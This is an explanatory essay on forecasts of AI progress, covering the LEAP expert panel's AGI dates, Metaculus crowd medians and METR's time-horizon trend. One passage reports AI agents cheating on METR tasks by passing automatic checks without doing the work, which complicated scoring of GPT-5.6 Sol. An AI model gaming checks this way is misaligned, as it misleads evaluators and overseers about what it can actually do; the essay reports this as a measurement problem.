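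The error came from an attempt to make the question scorable. People may disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, so the institute decided to let the panel itself judge. It asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose the slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best match for reality. Yarrow Bouchard noticed that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out the consequences. The report had run together three questions:

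- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
- What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer?
- What percentage of the panel will answer "rapid"?

The survey asked for a percentage of the panel. A footnote in the report described the answers as the chance that the panel would vote a certain way, but the main text presented them as the chance of rapid progress.

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. If it happens, they expect 90% of the panel to say so, and if it doesn't, they expect 20% of the panel to say so anyway. The share of votes they should expect is

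0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 36%

This is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule, which squares the errors. If the rule used absolute errors, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely case. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would think rapid progress only about 4% likely. The published figure could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what the experts believed.

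Few people are likely to have done this arithmetic. The question took up three and a half pages, most of them describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. titotal concluded that nobody can be sure which question the respondents thought they were answering.

The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the approach, saying that they need questions they can score and that asking about the panel as a whole separates one stubborn member's view from the likely consensus. They also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. These are fair points, but the correction changed only the description of the answers, which are still ambiguous. titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding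 a separate, scorable question about the panel.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) objected instead that even the slow scenario was very ambitious. That scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030. Someone who expected less had no suitable option, and the choice of scenarios may have made fast progress seem normal to everyone else.

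### What the panel's 2050 means

In its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast AGI itself. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, measured against people's performance in 2025, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that met this standard for lawyers, engineers and accountants would still not qualify if it fell short for psychotherapists. A footnote in the same announcement describes the target differently, as beating "top human performance" on most such tasks.

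The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that such a system exists. The median date, assuming this happens, was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Because 2050 depends on a condition that may fail, it is not the date by which the experts give AGI a 50% chance. Multiplying each conditional probability by 80% gives a rough overall forecast:

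| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

If the overall chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This is only an approximation, because the median answers to two questions need not describe any one person's view. But the forecast implies a 60% chance that AGI arrives after 2050 or never, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates it.

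The panel's date is also later than the 2042 that AI Impacts obtained for HLMI. If anything, the panel's target should come first, because HLMI includes physical work and has to be cheaper than people. The gap may arise partly because the curves that AI Impacts fits assign no probability to HLMI never arriving. The respondents also differ, since LEAP includes many people who don't do AI research.

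Another reason is that panel members were forecasting when a majority of them would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after the first system qualifies. They gave a probability that more than half would agree, which avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities. But a member who is sure that AGI will arrive should still give a low probability if they expect colleagues to keep denying it. The vote is also hypothetical for most of the period, since the panel is due to end in 2028.

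### Two early checks

Forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet, but the panel has answered questions with much earlier deadlines. In late 2025 it forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

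That seems like five years of expected progress in a few weeks, but the set had only 15 problems. A reader noted in a comment on the institute's post that, when the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The jump from 7% to 33% therefore came from four more correct answers, only two of them to problems that no leading model had solved before.

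Luck could also have contributed. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve at least five of the 15 about 5% of the time. The question counts the best score by any model, so if ten such models took the test independently, the chance that at least one would solve five or more would be nearly 40%. A better model is still a more likely explanation than luck. The forecast for 2026 has also already failed, because the institute will settle the question at 33% or higher. But the score is weak evidence that the experts were wrong by as much as five years.

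The median also hides people who saw more progress coming. A quarter of the superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

The other early check uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the eighth wave opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours.

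The experts' forecast now allows for only 18 more minutes of progress in almost eight months. It will probably prove too low, but it could still be right. Any panelists who answered in the last three days could have seen the result before giving their forecasts, so the result may have been slightly more surprising than the published medians suggest.

For a horizon of eight hours, the median date was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. In 2022 the superforecasters expected less from AI than the experts did, but they now give earlier dates on both this question and AGI. Many of the participants may be different people, so this doesn't prove that forecasters learned from their mistakes, though other answers from the panel also suggest that they did.

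In 2025, and again nine months later, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a scale from 1 to 10 where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one point, and some lowered it. The same people answered both times, so a change of sample can't explain the increase, though it could in the AI Impacts surveys. Forecasters who respond properly to news would also be expected to make a single upward revision like this one now and then.

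The panel has not forecast an AGI date since. Its next wave covered catastrophes, cybercrime and the decline of democracies, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, panelists forecast what would follow from slow or rapid AI progress. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Only one of those forecasts can ever be checked, because progress can't be both slow and rapid. The institute has not yet published an overall accuracy score for the panel.

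### Do missed benchmarks make the AGI dates too late?

The argument that they do is straightforward. Anyone who forecasts when AGI will arrive has to assume a rate of AI progress, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated that rate. Suppose an expert in 2026 expects AGI in 2050 because the remaining work would take 24 years at the pace they assume. If the true pace is twice as fast, the work takes 12 years and AGI arrives in 2038.

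This assumes that all the remaining work speeds up together. If only 8 of the 24 years are for skills that benchmarks measure well, doubling the pace of benchmark progress saves four years and moves the date to 2046. The other 16 years, for things such as learning on the job or handling the least predictable tasks in every profession, would not get shorter. The same error about benchmarks can therefore move the date by twelve years or by four, depending on how the remaining work is divided, which nobody has measured.

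The panel's definition makes the smaller correction more plausible. It requires AI to outperform good professionals in every non-physical occupation, so the date depends on the last occupation in which AI does so. Great progress in mathematics and programming may not bring that date closer. But programming is the skill most useful for building AI, and if AI speeds up its own development, progress on coding benchmarks could lead to faster progress in the slower skills. The size of this effect is one of the main differences between forecasting models.

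The institute published its scoring of the 2022 tournament in September 2025, seven months before the panel gave its AGI dates, so panelists who knew about the errors could already have allowed for them. If they did, a reader who moves the dates earlier for the same reason would count the evidence twice. Only newer forecasts can show whether the panel has corrected enough. The programming score and the time horizon both suggest that it hasn't, though the first comes from a test of 15 problems and the second is for a year that hasn't ended.

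Not every group has underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, examined forecasts on five benchmarks related to AI research and found that the median forecast was mostly accurate. Epoch loosely describes the respondents as junior AI professionals who expected HLMI by 2040. Their accuracy gives some support to earlier AGI dates, because people who held such dates judged the year's progress well. However, they may have done so because they followed AI research more closely, and a single year is too short to tell.

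The misses are therefore a reason to think that the panel's dates are somewhat late, but they don't show by how much. A better test would be to check whether the panelists who forecast benchmarks most accurately also give earlier AGI dates. If they do, the case for moving the median earlier becomes much stronger. The Forecasting Research Institute says it wants to find its most accurate forecasters and see what else they believe. A similar comparison in the tournament found no relationship between accuracy and beliefs about catastrophe, but that result may not apply to AGI dates, because someone can expect AGI soon without expecting a catastrophe.

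The 2022 participants also estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters said 1% and experts said 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83, and if he doesn't, both will be below 0.01. A well-informed observer in 2022 should have preferred the experts' forecast if they thought the chance was above 5%, the midpoint between the two, but a single outcome won't show whether the chance was that high.

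## An open crowd forecast that changes daily

The expert panel has given a date for AGI only once, but users of the forecasting website Metaculus have been giving dates continuously since 2020, on two questions open to anyone with an account. Anyone can watch this large group revise its forecasts from day to day, which occasional surveys don't allow.

### How Metaculus combines the forecasts

Each forecaster on Metaculus enters a probability distribution over dates, built from up to five smooth curves. Metaculus then takes the median of these forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones and normally leaving out those made by bots.

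Each forecast stands until its owner changes or withdraws it. A withdrawal can move the combined figure even when nobody has changed their mind. In Metaculus's example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the median is 60%. If the person who forecast 60% withdraws, the median falls to 50%. New participants can also move the figure, and the number of people forecasting on the harder AGI question rose from about 1,500 in early 2025 to 1,900 in June 2026.

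When a date question resolves, the basic score is

ln f(x)

where x is the date of the event and f is the height of the forecaster's probability curve on that date. Like the Brier score, this rewards people for stating what they believe. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the site averages the score over the whole period from a question's opening to its planned closing date, and counts any time after an early resolution as zero. Without that rule, people could gain by exaggerating the chance of an early event and correcting themselves later.

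The rule gives people very little incentive to keep their AGI forecasts up to date, because the questions are due to close around 2200. If the easier one resolves in September 2027, it will have been open for less than eight of its 180 years, and even someone who was right throughout would earn only about 4% of the full score.

Metaculus has a good record on other questions. For those that resolved in 2021, the crowd's Brier score was 0.108, much better than the 0.25 it would have received by always answering 50%. But those questions covered many subjects and had all resolved within a few years, so the score is weak evidence about AGI dates.

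### What would settle the two questions

The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), opened in January 2020 under the title *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened that August. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a copy of that question's conditions from March 2026. Each question has four conditions, and a single system must meet all of them.

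| Question | Condition | Current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Probably good enough |
| Weakly general AI | Score at least 90% on a robust Winograd test, such as Winogrande | Probably good enough, but few recent scores |
| Weakly general AI | Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Good enough at mathematics, but the training limit is a problem |
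| Weakly general AI | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, using less than 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration |
| First general AI | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No accepted demonstration |
| First general AI | Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or the equivalent, from written instructions | No accepted demonstration |
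| First general AI | Average at least 90% on MMLU | Met |
| First general AI | Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Unclear, with few recent scores |

In a Turing test, a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest of this kind, was last held in 2019, but the condition allows a similar test instead. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time after five-minute conversations, when the model was told to adopt a persona. That is good evidence for the easier question but not for the harder one, which gives judges two hours and tells them to ask questions that expose a machine.

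Winograd tests check whether a system can work out what an ambiguous word refers to. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on Winogrande in 2023, just below the threshold. Later models are very probably above it, but developers have largely stopped reporting scores on Winogrande and APPS. The evidence on MMLU is clearer, since DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.8% in January 2025.

The SAT condition shows how a question can become outdated. GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics, well above the roughly 600 needed for the 75th percentile. But developers now train models on much of the public web, which contains many old SAT papers, and they rarely publish which data they used. A model could be far better at mathematics than the question requires and still fail the condition because its training data included old SAT papers.

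In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores an underground temple and goes long periods without a reward, so learning by trial and error is slow. A hundred hours at 60 frames a second is 21.6 million frames. A program OpenAI described in 2018 sometimes found all 24 rooms, but only after about two billion frames. A general model might now learn the game much faster, but few laboratories have a reason to pay for the test needed to find out.

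The easier question also requires the system to be "unified", which rules out a bundle of specialised programs. The system must be able to explain its reasoning on an exam problem, for example, or identify objects as it plays the game. One trader bet against success in Manifold's play-money market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* because of this requirement and the Atari game.

The harder question also has a physical obstacle, because a robot must build the model car. Under the condition, the robot can work more slowly than a person.

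### The medians from 2020 to 2026

The early readings below come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, published soon after the release of GPT-4.

| Reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open | The Decoder |
| About 2022 | October 2042 | – | The Decoder |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
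| By February 2025 | – | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 | Metaculus, Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki, Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

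The largest change came between about 2022 and 2023, when the median for weakly general AI moved almost 17 years earlier. The Decoder said this was probably due to advances in language models. January 2026 passed without the question resolving, which is only weak evidence against a forecast that gave a 50% chance of success by then.

Between August 2025 and July 2026 the same median moved 16 months later, although only 11 months had passed. By October 2026 it was almost a year earlier than in July, and the median for the harder question was about two years earlier. Metaculus publishes these figures without reasons, and many AI systems came out in both periods, so the timing alone can't show what caused the changes.

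In the October reading, the middle half of the distribution for the harder question runs from March 2028 to October 2036. The median is much closer to the start of that range than to the end, and this skew pulls the average date later than the median. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which uses the same conditions, gives an average date of 2036. Much of the gap between it and Metaculus could come from comparing an average with a median.

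### How much should a sound forecast move?

Today's probability of AGI by a fixed date should equal the average of the probabilities one might give tomorrow. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Divisible Updating* notes that beliefs have this property when they are revised by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing probabilities in response to evidence.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, used it to work out how much a forecast should move in total. They measured movement by adding up the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

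E[Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)]

Here p₀ is the first probability and p_T is the last. A single step shows why the two sides match. With no predictable drift, E[p₁] = p₀, so the expected squared change is E[p₁²] − p₀². The expected fall in uncertainty is p₀ − p₀² − E[p₁] + E[p₁²], which is the same because p₀ and E[p₁] cancel. If a forecaster's movement regularly exceeds the fall in uncertainty, they are revising too much.

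Suppose someone's probability of AGI by 2035 goes from 10% to 40%, then to 20%, then to 50%. The movement is

0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.22

Meanwhile, uncertainty rises by 0.16 instead of falling, from 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This looks like the pattern of someone who changes their mind too easily.

But one such path proves nothing, because movement and the fall in uncertainty have to match only on average. Consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 10% and then learns the answer. If the event happens, the movement is 0.9² = 0.81, nine times the 0.09 fall in uncertainty. If it doesn't, the movement is only 0.01. The average movement is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, which equals the fall in uncertainty.

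Reaching 50% isn't suspicious either. Up to a fifth of sound forecasts that start at 10% can reach 50% at some point. If a fifth do, half of those will come true, which accounts for the full 10%.

Much larger swings would be stronger evidence of overreaction. A sound forecast that starts at 10% has an average total movement of 0.09 by the time the question settles, so its total can reach 2 or more in at most 4.5% of cases (0.09 / 2). Reaching 2 would take more than twenty swings of 30 percentage points each. When forecasts move less than that, a tester needs many of them, on separate questions, to tell overreaction from chance.

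*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people revise their beliefs too much after weak evidence and too little after strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If Metaculus users do the same, their AGI forecasts will move too much after ordinary news and too little after a breakthrough. The extra weight on recent forecasts could worsen the overreaction to ordinary news, because users who update their forecasts after a headline count for more than those who don't.

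### Why the date can properly move later

A median date doesn't have to follow the no-drift rule. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant, for example, the median date moves a year later with each year that passes without an arrival.

The median can also jump a long way even when the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose someone gives a 51% chance that AGI arrives in 2027 and a 49% chance that it arrives in 2040. Their median date is 2027. If 2027 passes without AGI, their median moves to 2040, even though they had already given a 49% chance to AGI arriving then.

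The same reasoning affects how to interpret the later dates for weakly general AI. On 31 August 2025, the crowd gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Linear interpolation between those points gives about a 34% chance of arrival by 20 June 2026. Someone who held this forecast and learned only that nothing had arrived by then would split the remaining 66% in half, which puts the new median at around May 2029.

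The crowd's actual median on 20 June was 23 June 2028, almost a year earlier than that. The date had therefore moved later by less than the passage of time alone would justify, so the move is not evidence that the crowd had become more sceptical. Either some forecasters had become more optimistic about AI, or many had not updated their old forecasts.

Waiting explains less of the change on the harder question, where the median moved from April 2030 to July 2032 between early 2025 and August of that year. It can't explain the move to an earlier date by October 2026, since waiting pushes dates later. But that move was fairly small in terms of probability. By the same straight-line method, the chance of weakly general AI by 3 September 2027 rose from about 38% in June to about 50% in October.

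### Would anyone recognise the arrival?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Much of the argument that followed was about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, reported two scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra got 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% with software that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

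The higher score circulated widely alongside the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the earlier model had used the standard software, so the fair comparison is between 7.8% and the lower score, 62.7%. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. The improvement is still very large after the correction.

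Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. On its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation describing this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". But the foundation said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". These statements are compatible, because a system can match people at learning new games and still fall short at other work.

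Three days after the release, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester, a consultancy, agrees in its blog post *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that Huang's claim was closer to marketing than measurement, but it also criticises Marcus. He had helped develop the test-based definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, but based his argument on ten requirements from a bet, some of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

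Marcus's objection to Huang is sound, but so is Forrester's complaint, because a critic who switches between definitions makes it just as hard to say when AGI has arrived. Metaculus's conditions have the advantage of predating Astra by years, so neither Astra's maker nor its critics could choose them to suit the result.

But the AGI claim doesn't settle either Metaculus question. The original rules of the easier one accept a developer's confident, credible statement that its system meets the four conditions. Brockman's statement was about AGI in general and didn't address conditions such as the SAT papers or the Atari game. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make it plausible that the model could learn the game, Montezuma's Revenge, quickly, but they don't demonstrate that it can. Under the original rules, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses settle disputes by majority vote.

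The easier question uses the date when the successful system and its capabilities were first publicly described, even if people only later agree that it qualified. In the October 2026 reading, the crowd gave a 25% chance to dates before 23 September, which had already passed. Some forecasters may have expected Metaculus to accept an existing system later, while others may not have updated their forecasts.

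Metaculus has also asked about claims instead of abilities. One question was whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of releasing GPT-5, that the model was AGI, and it resolved as "No". Such questions are easy to settle, but the answers depend on what a company chooses to announce.

For questions about ability, Metaculus follows the written conditions where it can, and its administrators may replace an obsolete test with an equivalent one. That might solve the problem of the Loebner Prize, but it is less clear what they could do about a limit on training data that no modern developer is likely to observe. When the facts are clear but a question's wording no longer fits them, Metaculus can annul the question, in which case it scores none of the forecasts.

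## Extrapolating the length of task AI can complete

A forecast that extends a measured trend is easier to check than a crowd's median date, because anyone with the data can redo the calculation. The best-known such trend is the growth of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task AI can complete. Task length here means the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes.

### From timed tasks to a doubling time

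*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and computer security. The shortest take a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run much faster. Software scores every attempt.

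METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks and timed them. They made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR had no usable times for 21 tasks and relied on researchers' estimates.

AI agents then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands and edit files. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

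p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Fitting the curve gives h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the model succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, about 80% of 12-minute tasks and about 20% of five-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore about 12 minutes. For real models, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

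The last step was to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. On the fitted line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that release dates play no part in calculating the horizons, so the exponential growth comes from the data rather than from the method.

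### A working month by 2029, or by the end of 2026

If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

and the time needed to reach a horizon H is d · log₂(H / H₀). Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 with a horizon of about 60 minutes. A working month is 167 hours, and log₂ 167 is about 7.4, so the horizon has to double 7.4 times. At 207 days per doubling that takes about 4.2 years, which leads to May 2029. At 89 days it takes 1.8 years, which leads to December 2026.

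METR (2026) revised its estimates in January 2026 and found that the length of task AI can complete doubled every 196 days for models released since 2019, every 131 days for those since 2023 and every 89 days for those since 2024. The table applies these three rates to the targets in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trend to tasks lasting a working day, week, month and year. Every projection starts from a task length of 60 minutes in February 2025.

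| Horizon | Doublings needed | 207 days each | 131 days each | 89 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (a day) | 3.0 | November 2026 | March 2026 | November 2025 |
| 40 hours (a week) | 5.3 | March 2028 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| 167 hours (a month) | 7.4 | May 2029 | October 2027 | December 2026 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 11.0 | May 2031 | January 2029 | October 2027 |

A long data window includes more models and averages out short bursts of progress, but a short one may better reflect how developers now train models. Kwa and colleagues' central estimate for reaching a one-month horizon was mid-2029, but they noticed that o3 was above the long-run trend line. They wrote that the date could be 2027 or even late 2026 if progress followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025. They had little confidence in that trend because it was based on only seven models.

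An error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. This shift equals 1.2 doublings and would move the date when AI reaches a one-month horizon by three and a half months at the fast rate or eight months at the slow one. The choice between the two rates moves that date by almost two and a half years.

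### The record since March 2025

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, offers an early check on the extrapolation. A horizon of 60 minutes in February that doubled every 207 days would have reached about 150 minutes by November. In its January revision, METR estimated the model's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

The revision also made the trend steeper. METR enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and on the new set the measured horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. This change, which came from different tasks and testing software rather than any new ability, is enough to bring the one-month date forward by five months.

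In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut would still leave Opus 4.5 at 256 minutes, well above the original trend.

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview that same month, about 13 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the three rates in the table gives horizons of roughly 4, 8 and 22 hours for that date. METR's estimate was "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's work. This rules out the original rate. But lines from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the two ends of that interval give doubling times from about 70 to 130 days, and dates for a one-month horizon from July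 2026 to October 2027.

People close to the work were surprised too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher explains that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Her January 2026 forecasts started to look much too conservative within about a month.

Cheating then made the measurements harder to interpret. An agent can sometimes pass a task's automatic check without doing the work, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and may change their scores. In June 2026 METR gave three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and did not consider them robust. The horizon is longer if those runs count as successes rather than failures, and the difference can be large when only a few long tasks determine the result.

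On 20 November 2026 METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential improvement in some abilities and weaker results on tasks that need judgement.

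The original trend predicted the shape of the growth well but badly underestimated its speed. Progress since Mythos would have to slow to about one doubling a year for AI to reach a one-month horizon on tasks like METR's as late as mid-2029. The faster trend that Kwa and colleagues mentioned with little confidence has been more accurate so far.

### Too few long tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the set of tasks it had used until November as "nearly saturated", leaving little room to measure further progress. METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours on those tasks are unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. METR had measured human times for just five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

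Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. To time four people on a one-month task, METR would have to pay for four months of skilled work, and some of them would fail the task. So the lengths of the longest tasks will probably remain estimates.

ErnestScribbler tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more, rising by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical engineer, and the trend would understate growth.

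Another objection is that multiplying a task's length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, which predicted held-out results better. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for a model than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 to 30 minutes adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

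Part of the apparent acceleration since 2024 could therefore come from models crossing that easy stretch. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes. But between February and November 2025, horizons grew from 60 minutes to 320, entirely above that stretch, which is one doubling every 113 days. That is slower than one doubling every 89 days but still much faster than the original trend.

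In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that no existing measure of AI has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer. If he is right, an exponential rise in time horizons doesn't show that intelligence is rising exponentially. Forecasters could still predict the horizon itself, just as they can predict marathon times without a scale for athletic ability.

### Success half the time

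A 50% horizon is the length of task at which an AI is expected to succeed half of the time, and few employers would accept a worker who fails that often. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's reply is that the 80% horizon has grown at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days in the original data. If so, higher reliability arrives later but on the same curve. How much later depends on how success falls with length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human-equivalent work. Its probability of success is then

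p = 2^(−t/h)

For p = 99%, the task length t is about h/69, where h is the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore have a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. Increasing the 99% horizon to 16 hours would take 6.1 more doublings, which is about one and a half years if each doubling takes 89 days, or three and a half years if each takes 207 days.

The delay could be longer. Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR measured a quarter to a sixth. On the logistic curve in the earlier example, with β at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about a two-hundredth of the 50% horizon, or five minutes for the same AI model. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

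### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks come with full instructions and an automatic test of success. Most jobs have neither, and they depend on other people and on knowledge of what happened before. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that the trend holds for messier work, though even METR's messier tasks are scored automatically.

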